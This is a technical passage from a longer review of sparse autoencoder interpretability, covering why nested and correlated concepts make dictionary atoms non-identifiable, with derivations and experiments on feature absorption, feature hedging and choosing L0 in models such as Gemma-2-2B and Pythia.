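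Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on three labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, geography and species. Average F1 at every level was highest in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. In the largest dictionary trained on Gemini embeddings, a latent for words beginning with "a" was active on 93% to 100% of the words in four groups (*ab*, *ah*, *ap* and *as*). Each group also had a separate latent, which was active on 75% to 87% of that group's words. The larger dictionaries could also use more latents per input, so size alone may not explain the improvement. Because the labels only record whether a concept is present, the test can't show whether the directions for the child concepts are right.

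### Chains and general hierarchies

The theorem covers only two levels, but the same algebra applies to deeper hierarchies. The derivation below starts from the identity and does not include the error bounds that Peng and colleagues prove for two levels.

Add a concept *place* above *city*, present in 25% of tokens. Now 15% of tokens contain only *place*, 8% contain *place* and *city*, and 2% contain all three. If the strengths vary freely, the first group lies on a line, the second fills part of a plane containing that line, and the third fills part of a three-dimensional space containing that plane. Mathematicians call such a nested sequence of subspaces a flag. The data fix the flag, but inside it we can replace

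a_city by a_city − λ₁a_place

a_capital by a_capital − λ₂a_city − λ₃a_place

for any non-negative λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, without changing which concepts are active on which inputs. If all three are 1 and all true strengths are 1, the code of a capital changes from (1, 1, 1) to (4, 2, 1). The concepts higher up take on more of the strength of those below them.

A chain of n concepts leaves n(n−1)/2 parameters undetermined, one for each pair of ancestor and descendant. Independent subspace analysis leaves the same number undetermined for a block of n sources, but its rotations can mix every atom with every other. In a chain, an atom can change only by adding multiples of its ancestors' atoms, so the direction of the most general concept is determined exactly and that of the most specific concept is the least determined.

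Real hierarchies also branch and merge. *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models* (Gu and Xu, 2019) describes such hierarchies for educational tests, where a student cannot have a skill without its prerequisites. In one example, skill 1 is a prerequisite for skills 2 and 4, which are both prerequisites for skill 3, so only 6 of the 16 combinations of skills can occur. Gu and Xu study a different problem, how to learn which skills each test item requires, but their hierarchies apply directly here.

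If the four skills were concepts with atoms, the data would fix the atom of skill 1. They would fix the atoms of skills 2 and 4 only up to adding a multiple of skill 1's atom, and the atom of skill 3 only up to adding multiples of the other three, leaving five free numbers in total. In general, the data fix the subspace spanned by a concept's atom and those of its ancestors, provided that strengths vary freely and every concept outside this group is sometimes absent when the concept is present.

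The remaining freedom is small relative to the size of the dictionary, but it is concentrated in the directions of specific concepts, often the ones people want to find. Peng and colleagues' largest Gemini dictionary has about 400 million entries, and they found 114,762 parent-child pairs among its latents. If these pairs held exactly for the true atoms, each would leave one number free, so the total would be about 0.03% of the number of entries. Indirect ancestors would add more.

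Causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden causes from observations, has a result of the same form. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) studies data from interventions on the hidden variables. When the observations are a linear mixture of these variables and each intervention only changes how a variable depends on its causes, the variable can be recovered up to a linear function of its ancestors. If the intervention cuts the dependence entirely, the variable itself can be recovered, up to scale. The ancestors that mix into a variable there mix into an atom in our setting, while a concept's coefficient mixes with those of its descendants.

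### Categories that cover every case

The parent in Theorem 3 always has exactly one child present, yet its direction is recoverable. This depends entirely on free amplitudes. Suppose instead that the parent's amplitude always equals the sum of its children's, as it does if every city is either *capital* or *other city* and all strengths are 1. Then for any vector v,

z_p a_p + Σ z_c a_c = z_p (a_p − v) + Σ z_c (a_c + v)

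where the sums run over the children. The terms with v cancel because Σ z_c = z_p.

This ambiguity is much worse than the one for a nested pair. There, one free number moved the child's atom within a known plane, but here v can be any vector in the activation space. For example, choosing v = a_city − a_French turns the atom for *city* into a_French. The atoms for *capital* and *other city* would shift to compensate, and the dictionary would still reconstruct every token's activation exactly. Because the codes don't change, no assumption about them can help, whether it concerns sparsity, independence or which values occur together.

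The data determine the category sums, a_city + a_capital (2% of tokens) and a_city + a_other (8%), and therefore their difference, a_capital − a_other. We can tell how capitals differ from other cities, but not how much of either sum is due to being a city.

Statisticians call the same problem in regression the dummy variable trap. A model with an intercept and a separate effect for every category has one parameter too many, so they usually drop one category or require the effects to average to zero. Dropping *other city* would make the parent's atom a_city + a_other and the remaining child's atom a_capital − a_other. Requiring a weighted average of zero would give the children the atoms 0.8(a_capital − a_other) and −0.2(a_capital − a_other). These point in opposite directions, so this dictionary would violate restricted isometry.

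This can happen even if the children do not exclude one another. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) models a family such as *fruit* with child atoms uᵢ = v + αrᵢ, where v is a direction that all the children share, rᵢ is a part specific to each child, and α sets the size of that part. Each child is present or absent independently, with strength 1. If k children are present, the activation is the sum of their atoms, which contains kv. The amplitude of the shared direction is therefore the number of children present, and the data determine only the atoms uᵢ.

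Zhang and colleagues also require v and all the rᵢ to be unit vectors orthogonal to one another. Even this doesn't fix v. The conditions settle the part of v that lies in the space spanned by the child atoms and the length of the rest, but the rest can point in any direction perpendicular to that space. The uncertainty shrinks as families grow. For K children, any two admissible choices of v have a cosine of at least

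(K − α²)/(K + α²)

With α = 1, this is 0.33 for two children and 0.82 for ten. If a family has many children and their specific parts are orthogonal, the average of the child atoms is close to the shared direction in any case.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments on a small language model, Pythia-160m, are consistent with this. Adding a family's parent direction to the activations of layer 6 raised the model's scores for the parent category, while adding random directions had less effect. But adding a child direction produced the same median shift as adding the parent direction. They conclude that the effect belongs to the family's subspace, not to a unique parent atom. We would also expect this result if the true parent atom were unique and the child directions contained some of it, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

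### Concepts that never occur apart

If the codes always satisfy a linear equation w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … = 0, we can add wᵢv to each atom aᵢ, for any vector v, without changing the data. Exhaustive categories are one case, where the parent's amplitude minus the sum of its children's amplitudes is zero. Another is two concepts that always occur together in a constant ratio r, where z₂ − rz₁ = 0.

If every city mentioned in a collection of texts is a capital, the 8% of tokens with ordinary cities are absent, and no remaining input shows a_city by itself. If both strengths are always 1, the data determine only the sum a_city + a_capital. If the strengths vary but capital's is always r times city's, the data determine only the direction of a_city + r·a_capital.

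If the strengths vary freely, the data still determine the plane, but L0 can't identify the two atoms within it, as noted in the first section. Each atom can now include some of the other, so two numbers are undetermined instead of one.

Nesting approaches exact co-occurrence as the parent appears less often without the child. In the running example, mixing some of a_capital into the parent's atom adds 0.08 active atoms per token, one for each ordinary city. If only one city token in a thousand were an ordinary city, the increase would fall to 0.0001. The parent's direction would still be fixed in theory, but in practice a small reconstruction error elsewhere could easily outweigh the difference.

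## Why does the sparsity penalty merge a general concept into a specific one?

When one concept is nested in another, as *capital* is in *city*, many dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so reconstruction error alone doesn't determine which dictionary a sparse autoencoder learns. The sparsity penalty selects among them, and it usually favors one in which the atom for *capital* includes the direction of *city* and the *city* latent is inactive on capitals. Chanin and colleagues named this outcome feature absorption.

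### What a capital costs

The true dictionary represents a capital as a_city + a_capital, with two coefficients of 1, so L0 and L1 are both 2. The merged atom (a_city + a_capital)/√2 also has length 1, but it represents the same capital with a single coefficient of √2, so L0 is 1 and L1 is 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, and an ordinary city has an L0 and L1 of 1 in both.

In intermediate dictionaries, the atom for *capital* points along a_capital + δa_city. If all atoms have length 1, the *city* latent's coefficient on a capital is 1 − δ, and the *capital* latent's is √(1 + δ²).

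| δ | L0 of a capital | L1 of a capital | Average L0 per token | Average L1 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true atoms) | 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.62 | 0.12 | 0.112 |
| 1 (full absorption) | 1 | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.108 |

L1 keeps falling as δ goes from 0 to 1, and the reconstruction never gets worse, so gradient descent can follow this path to full absorption with any positive penalty weight. L0 falls only at δ = 1, when the *city* latent switches off.

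Chanin and colleagues prove the same result but calculate L1 slightly differently. They don't normalize the child's atom, which has length √(1 + δ²), so the L1 of a capital is 2 − δ. The average L1 therefore falls as δ grows, at a rate equal to the child's frequency. This overstates the saving as 1 per capital, when it is 0.59 for atoms of fixed length, but L1 falls in both cases.

Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues found it in a batch TopK SAE, which keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs, in this case an average of two per input. The data had 12 orthogonal concepts. The parent occurred in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten concepts in 15%. Inputs therefore contained an average of 0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14 concepts, slightly more than the limit of two latents. With absorption, the SAE uses one latent instead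 of two when the parent and child occur together, which lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.9.

The weights for full absorption in the running example are:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on an ordinary city | Activation on a capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | a_city − a_capital | a_city | 1 | 0 |
| Capital | √2 a_capital | (a_city + a_capital)/√2 | 0 | 1.41 |

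The *city* latent is correct only in its decoder direction, and the *capital* latent is correct only in which tokens activate it. The cosine between each latent's encoder and decoder directions is only 0.71. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch could help detect absorption, although it may have other causes.

### Why two nested atoms are unstable

The calculation above compares only one family of weights. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that any local optimum of the L1 objective must satisfy if the codes can be any non-negative numbers. For two latents, the condition uses the second latent's activations after subtracting their mean and rescaling them so that their lowest value is −1. The negative of the cosine between the two atoms must lie within the range of these rescaled activations on the inputs where the first latent is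 off.

In the true dictionary, *capital* is always off when *city* is off, so the only rescaled value of *capital* on those inputs is −1. The condition then requires a cosine of 1, so the two atoms must be identical. Distinct nested atoms are therefore never optimal, regardless of the angle between them or how rare the child is.

The absorbed dictionary satisfies this condition. When its *city* latent is off, the *capital* latent is sometimes on, and the *capital* latent's rescaled activations range from −1 to 49, which includes the negative of the cosine, −0.71. The condition also holds in the other direction. Absorption has turned two nested concepts into mutually exclusive ones, which an L1 dictionary can represent stably.

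Feature splitting can also produce this merging. In splitting, a wider dictionary replaces a general latent with several more specific ones, such as *algebra* and *geometry* in place of *math*. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting with a leftover category, here "city that is not a capital".

Instability doesn't always lead to a full merger. Suppose that on capitals the two strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and let λ be the weight of the L1 penalty. A small δ lowers the penalty by about λδ/2 per capital. It also leaves some capitals outside the wedge between the two atoms, which adds an average squared error of about δ³/12. For small δ the penalty falls by more than the error rises, so some absorption lowers the total loss at any λ. But the best δ is only about √(2λ), or 0.1 for λ = 0.005. Absorption is strong when the parent's strength rarely falls far below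 the child's, as when both are always 1.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On the kind of text the SAE was trained on, none of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs formed by the 3,700 latents that were active often enough violated it. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and most of these were nested. For example, one latent responded to French loanwords in English text, but on French text it was active very widely, including whenever a latent for words like "as" was active. We would expect this difference between training-like text and other text if training removes nested pairs.

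Some dictionaries contain many nested latents, such as the SAE for Gemini embeddings that Peng and colleagues examined. This may be consistent with Dorrell's condition, which is for L1. A limit on L0 does not favor absorption if the concepts' strengths vary so freely that the parent's latent would still have to be active on most of the child's inputs.

### Absorption in simulations

In Chanin and colleagues' four-concept experiment from the first section, the two latents for the nested pair matched the pattern in the table of weights above. The L1 weight was only 0.00003, but even a penalty that small can determine which solution has the lower loss when their reconstruction errors are nearly equal.

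A merged atom contains the parent and the child in a fixed ratio, which is a disadvantage if the parent's strength varies. In the simulation of partial absorption in the previous section, the parent's latent corrected this ratio by activating weakly. An input with both concepts at strength 1 had activations of 0.22 and 1.27, for an L1 of 1.49. This is close to the 1.41 of a full merger and well below the 2 of the true atoms, although L0 is still 2. Partial absorption can therefore achieve most of the L1 reduction of a full merger even if the parent's latent rarely switches off.

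Merging can also occur without strict nesting. In another simulation, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The true atoms then give the sparser exact reconstruction, because a dictionary with a mixed child atom would need a second atom to represent the child alone. But the trained SAE learned an inexact reconstruction instead. When both concepts were present at strength 1, the parent's latent had an activation of 0.67 and the child's had 1.05. When the child was present alone, its latent had an activation of 0.95 and the parent's had 0.

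These activations imply that the child's atom had a cosine of about 0.31 with the parent's. On inputs with the child alone, the reconstruction therefore included about 0.3 of the parent, even though the parent was absent. The same overlap reduced L1 from 2 to 1.72 on the other 95% of the child's inputs, where the parent was also present.

We can estimate how this trade-off depends on the exceptions. Let q be the share of the child's occurrences that lack the parent. A small δ adds a squared error of about qδ² per occurrence of the child and lowers the penalty by about (1 − q)λδ, so the best value is

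δ ≈ λ(1 − q)/(2q)

Absorption therefore weakens as exceptions become more common and strengthens as the penalty increases. In an earlier example, one capital in 200 occurred without *city*, which is enough in theory to make the atoms identifiable. But with λ = 0.005, the formula gives δ ≈ 0.5 and the exact objective gives about 0.4, so the learned atom is still badly tilted.

Better training may not prevent this merging. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies of concepts create absorbed solutions that are partial minima, meaning that adjusting one set of weights while holding the others fixed can't improve them. Training can therefore stop at such a solution even if a better one exists.

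### First letters in a language model

Nobody knows a language model's true atoms, so Chanin and colleagues studied the first letter of a token, a concept whose presence they could check without knowing its atom. First letters give many nested pairs, such as "starts with S" and the token "short", which always starts with S. The researchers gave the language model Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the model's activations at that last word.

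They then trained a linear probe for each letter. Each probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activations indicates that a word starts with that letter. They compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. For each letter, usually one or two latents had directions that clearly matched the probe's, but no SAE classified the letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, words that activated these latents usually did start with the letter, but the latents missed many other words that did. In SAEs with a high L0, they missed fewer words but were also active on words that start with other letters.

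In one of their examples, a latent for a specific word carries the missing information. In an SAE for layer 3 with an average L0 of 59, latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times as strong as latent 6510's usual activation, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

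To test whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 changed this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. When they removed only the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the S direction on "short", but the SAE had put that direction in a different latent, 1085.

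To measure how common this is, they defined an *absorption rate* for each letter:

1. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the best single latent and add another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for upper-case and lower-case L.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
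3. For each of these words, estimate the effect of removing each latent. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.
4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

This measure is conservative because it misses words on which the main latent is only weakened and words where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, and changing the original word no longer has much effect.

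Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs that they trained themselves on smaller models. Rates were higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. The effect of L0 follows from the sparsity argument. Width probably matters because only a latent specific to a word can absorb that word's first letter, and wider dictionaries have room for more such latents. Rates varied a lot between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers.

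### What later measurements found

Later work has supported the link between sparsity and absorption, but the estimated rates depend heavily on the metric. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, now calculates how much of the activation's component along the probe's direction comes from latents other than the main ones, instead of removing latents to see what the model does. This works at every layer and can detect partial absorption, but it doesn't check whether the model uses those latents. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) infers from SAEBench's results that SAEs with a low L0 have high absorption scores.

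*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 for batch TopK SAEs with an average L0 of 40, and 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained as nested dictionaries of increasing size. Google has since used the same kind of training loss in its Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák repeated the first-letter test on Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12, with about 16,000 latents, and found lower absorption rates, which fell from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445. Dvořák notes that the curve has the same shape as SAEBench's, but the rates are about a third of those for SAEBench's reference SAEs.

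Dvořák also compared the two metrics on a different concept, whether a word is capitalized. Under the projection metric, the absorption rate was 12%, against 3% for random directions. Under the removal metric, none of the 727 candidate words in Gemma-2-2B or the 273 in the larger Gemma-2-9B counted as absorbed. The larger model could do the task, since it identified capitalized words with 91% accuracy. Dvořák suggests that the SAE spreads capitalization over several latents (an effect of correlation called hedging), so that no single latent replaces the main one.

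This is a small result by an individual researcher, and only one concept had enough data, but it shows a weakness in each metric. The projection metric can count a latent that contains part of a concept's direction even if the model doesn't rely on that latent. The removal metric depends on how well the model does the task. On first letters, its rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection metric stayed near 60%.

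### When children collapse into their parent

In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues use "feature absorption" for nearly the opposite of what Chanin and colleagues mean by it. For Chanin and colleagues, the parent's latent stops firing and the child's latent takes over its direction. In *HiPACE*, the children's latents disappear and a single parent latent represents the whole family.

The model is the one from the previous section, where each child's atom uᵢ = v + αrᵢ combines the family's shared direction v with a specific part rᵢ. If k children are present, the activation is

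x = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k)

Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to represent x, with a penalty of λ for each active atom. The first uses the k child atoms. It has no error, so it costs λk. The second uses only v, with a coefficient of k. It loses the specific parts, which adds a squared error of α²k, but it needs only one atom, so it costs α²k + λ. The parent is cheaper if λ(k − 1) exceeds α²k, which gives the threshold

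λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

For example, with α = 0.5 and three children present, the threshold for λ is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, the loss is 0.9 with separate child atoms and 1.05 with the parent atom, so separate child atoms are better. At λ = 0.5, the loss is 1.5 with the child atoms and 1.25 with the parent atom, so the parent atom replaces them.

| | Chanin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
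|---|---|---|
| Latent that goes missing | the parent's, when a child is present | the children's |
| What the remaining atom contains | child and parent directions | the shared direction only |
| Reconstruction | exact if strengths are fixed | loses the children's specific parts |
| Penalty needed | any positive weight | above α²k/(k − 1) |
| Children present at once | one is enough | at least two |

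The child atoms in HiPACE already contain v, so the "child coding" option is itself an absorbed dictionary in Chanin and colleagues' sense. A dictionary that kept the general and specific parts separate would use v and k of the rᵢ, with a penalty of λ(k + 1), which is always larger than the penalty for the k child atoms. This more interpretable dictionary is therefore never optimal under the sparsity penalty, and the threshold only marks where one kind of merging replaces another.

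Zhang and colleagues checked the threshold on synthetic data, using 30 combinations of family size and α². The penalty at which the parent gave a lower loss on at least half the relevant samples was always within 5.3% of the prediction. But this check calculates the two losses directly, so it confirms the algebra and is little evidence about training. They also trained TopK SAEs on 16 of the combinations. In 12, the transition came within one step of the predicted number of active latents. In the other four, which all had families of 16 children, the SAEs learned a mixture of parent and specific atoms.

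The evidence from real language models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested the small model Pythia-160m on families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in hierarchies. They preregistered the test, fixing the measure and the criterion for success before the main analysis. For each family, they ran the children through an SAE one at a time and calculated how often the most active latent was the same one. Families with a higher estimated threshold should collapse less, so Zhang and colleagues predicted a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower between the threshold and this measure. The correlation was +0.41, so the prediction failed, with the opposite sign to the one expected. A follow-up on Pythia-160m and the larger Pythia-410m also failed, with correlations of +0.12 and +0.49.

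They trace much of this failure to family size. In a family of K children, a latent has a 1/K chance of being the most active by luck, so small families seem to collapse more. After they corrected for this, the correlations nearly disappeared. They also tested one child at a time, but the theory predicts collapse only when at least two are present.

Zhang and colleagues then developed a different measure, the *parent-child gap*. It compares how closely the SAE's decoder directions match a family's shared direction with how closely they match the directions of its children. They chose the details of the measure using 50 families, then tested it unchanged on new ones. After adjusting for family size, the correlation between the gap and the estimated threshold was −0.605 in layer 6 (75 families) and −0.914 in layer 11 (41 families). Groups of unrelated nouns didn't produce correlations this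 strong.

These results replicate a pattern on new data, but they don't directly test the threshold. The two layers needed different definitions of the shared direction, and layer 6's definition did no better than the unrelated groups in layer 11. The estimated threshold depends only on family size and α², so at a fixed family size it varies only with α². The correlation may only mean that the more the children in a family differ, the better the dictionary represents them individually. A more direct test would vary the SAE's sparsity and check for a collapse at the predicted point.

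A further experiment combined the activations of one to four children, and the shared direction became more active as children were added. Adding any vectors that share a component would produce the same result, so it gives little support to the argument based on the sparsity penalty.

In Zhang and colleagues' intervention experiment, described in the previous section, the parent direction and a child direction each raised the model's score for the parent category by a median of 0.0523. The reversed parent direction lowered it by a median of 0.0474, and random directions had a median effect close to zero. Removing the parent direction lowered the score by only 0.0086.

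## What happens when concepts are correlated but not nested?

The concepts "hospital" and "nurse" often occur together in text, but each also occurs without the other. Under the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, a sufficiently large dictionary with near-optimal error will therefore recover both atoms. SAEs still often mix such concepts, even in simulations where a perfect dictionary exists.

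### One latent for two concepts

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies the smallest case, an SAE with one latent and two concepts. The concepts have orthogonal unit atoms a₁ and a₂, and each has strength 1 when present. Ideally, the latent would learn a₁ and ignore concept 2.

Squared error favors something else. Suppose the latent has an activation of 1 when concept 1 is present and 0 otherwise. The SAE then outputs its offset b on inputs without concept 1 and b + d on inputs with it, where d is the latent's atom. The error is lowest if each output equals the average of the inputs it reconstructs:

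b = P(2 | not 1) a₂

b + d = a₁ + P(2 | 1) a₂

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

d = a₁ + [P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)] a₂

The bracket is a difference between conditional averages, which is zero under pairwise mean independence. The atom tilts toward a₂ if concept 2 is more common alongside concept 1, and away from a₂ if it is less common. Chanin and colleagues named this effect "feature hedging".

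In their experiments, concept 1 was present in 25% of inputs:

| Relation | P(2 given 1) | P(2 given not 1) | Predicted amount of a₂ | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | a₁ alone, with an offset of 0.2a₂ |
| Nested | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | about a quarter as much a₂ as a₁ |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | some a₂ at a weak penalty, none at a strong one |
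| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | a negative amount of a₂ |

The formula gets the direction right in every row, as well as the offset in the first. (In the nested case, the prediction rises to 0.24 if the offset is zero and the latent can be more active when both concepts are present.)

For the positively correlated pair, the SAE hedged with an L1 weight of 0.001 but not with 0.1. Chanin and colleagues explain that mixing in concept 2 makes the latent slightly active on inputs that contain only concept 2, and a strong penalty discourages this. The formula doesn't fully account for the result, since a decoder component of 0.1 would still lower the error even if the latent never responded to concept 2 alone. A stronger penalty doesn't help with the nested pair, because the child never occurs alone, or with the negatively correlated pair, because a negative component never makes the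 latent more active.

As a control, the researchers gave the SAE two latents and kept the weak penalty of 0.001. The SAE recovered both atoms perfectly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. The data were the same, so the missing latent caused the mixing. Absorption, by contrast, comes from the sparsity penalty and occurs when each concept has its own latent.

### Hedging in wider dictionaries

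The derivation extends to any number of latents. Suppose each latent tracks its own concept correctly but some concepts have no latent. The decoder with the lowest squared error then adds a multiple of every missing concept's atom to each learned atom. The multiples are the coefficients from a linear regression of each missing concept on the represented ones.

A weak correlation with one missing concept does little harm, but a dictionary may be missing many concepts. If 1,000 missing concepts with orthogonal atoms each have a coefficient of 0.01 for the same latent, together they add a stray component of length 0.32 to the learned atom, which lowers its cosine with the true atom to 0.95.

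Nobody knows which concepts an SAE for a language model is missing, so Chanin and colleagues added latents and measured how the old ones changed. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 additional latents, and trained both SAEs on another 250 million. If an old atom contained part of a concept that now has its own latent, that part should disappear. Their *hedging degree* is the average difference between the two versions of the old atoms, counting only the part in the span of the new atoms, minus the value for random directions. They compared decoder directions because absorption mainly changes a parent's encoder.

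In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. In one example, a new latent responded to code that loads style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such files.

This is good evidence that old latents contained directions that a wider SAE assigns to other latents. It is weaker evidence about the network's own concepts, because a new latent may itself be a mixture of concepts.

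### When L0 is too low or too high

An SAE can have a latent for every concept and still be unable to activate all the latents an input needs. If an input contains hospital and nurse but only one latent may be active, the SAE has to leave one of them out. When the true atoms are orthogonal and both concepts have strength 1, the squared error is 1. Tilting the SAE's atom for nurse 10 degrees toward the atom for hospital reduces this error to 0.66, while the error on an input with only nurse rises from 0 to just 0.03.

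Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with batch TopK SAEs, which let the researcher set the average L0 directly. Their first simulation had five concepts, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One concept was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned the true atoms.

The researchers started the SAE at the true atoms with L0 set to 1.8, and training moved it away from them. The latents for the four other concepts all acquired a positive component of the first concept, but no component of one another. When they made the correlations negative, the components became negative too. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter" only because the two rarely occur together.

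A larger simulation had 50 correlated concepts and a true L0 of 11. The SAE learned every atom at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, all the latents were mixtures, and those for common concepts were the worst. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

When L0 is set too low, the SAE learns the wrong atoms because they reconstruct better than the true ones. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true atoms had an error of 4.88. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAE explained more than twice as much variance as the true one. Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against L0, and on such a plot the true dictionary would look worse than the trained one. The synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso shows a milder version of this pattern, in which stronger correlations raised the variance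 that SAEs explained but slightly lowered how well their latents detected the true concepts.

The ambiguity of nested concepts suggests why a high L0 causes problems. Mixing a_hospital into the atom for nurse normally requires an extra active atom on inputs with a nurse but no hospital. If the SAE has room for another active atom on those inputs, the mixing isn't penalized. Hospital and nurse then become as ambiguous as city and capital, even though the data contain enough information to separate them.

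Training also corrects one of the two errors more easily than the other. In the 50-concept simulation, SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and were gradually lowered to 11 learned the correct atoms, while SAEs that started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many incorrect ones. The mixtures learned at a low L0 seem to be a local minimum.

### Finding the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate it. They expect an atom that represents one concept to have almost no overlap with inputs that lack that concept, and an atom that mixes many concepts to overlap with many inputs.

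For a batch of b inputs, the score is the (n × b)-th highest value among the projections of every input onto every decoder direction, after subtracting the offset. If n is well above the true L0, this value probably belongs to a latent whose concept is absent, so it should be small. The method is to train SAEs at many L0 settings and find the one with the lowest score. In the 50-concept simulation, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both n = 12 and n = 18. The average absolute cosine between pairs of learned atoms was also lowest at that L0.

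They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B. In layer 12, the score for batch TopK SAEs was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250 for every n they tried. The score for JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, had a clear minimum in that range only for n = 16,000. In layer 5, the score was lowest at a higher L0, within a wide range where it barely changed, but it rose steeply as L0 fell below about 200.

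As a check, they tested whether a classifier could detect a concept from a few latents, using more than 100 tasks. Performance peaked near the point where the score starts to rise steeply. Most public SAEs with a listed L0 have values below 100, so they may be too sparse.

Classification tests when latents are active but gives little evidence of whether their atoms point in the right direction. A single L0 may also not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, most projections in layer 12 were even closer to zero than at 200, but a second group had become large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. This could explain why JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did better at high L0.

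### Known concepts in two language models

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested correlated concepts in real activations. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could set the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science, anywhere from 0 to 1 by oversampling sentences that had both. They trained dictionaries on activations from a middle layer of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, without changing the models.

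The experiments compared ReLU and TopK SAEs with two less common designs. SpADE activates latents according to their distance from the input, which allows for more irregular arrangements of concepts. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences and assume that only a few concepts differ between them. Linear probes, which use the labels, provided a supervised baseline.

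The researchers scored recovery by finding the latent whose activation correlated best with each concept value, then averaging these correlations. A score of 1 would mean single latents match the concepts up to order and scale. Probes scored well above the autoencoders until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. Probe and SpADE scores were steady up to a training correlation of 0.5 and then fell. SSAEs scored best or nearly best among the unsupervised methods, and their scores stayed steady even at a training correlation of 1. TopK SAEs also did well, except on positive sentiment.

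The autoencoders' scores were far from ideal, mainly because each concept was split across several latents. Classifiers usually needed about ten latents to reach their best performance on a concept. Most latents were informative about only one concept, so the main problem was not correlation or the mixing that the simulations would suggest.

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether the best latent for a concept could control that concept alone. They set the latent to five times its maximum activation and used probes in the final layer to measure how every concept changed. They defined *selectivity* as the latent's effect on its own concept value divided by the sum of its effects on the values of other concepts.

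| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

These numbers look worse than they are, because each latent can affect seven to nine values of other concepts. At a selectivity of 0.3, the intended effect is still at least twice the average side effect. But the side effects are widespread, and they are about as large when the training concepts are almost uncorrelated, so correlation in the dictionary's training data can't be their main cause.

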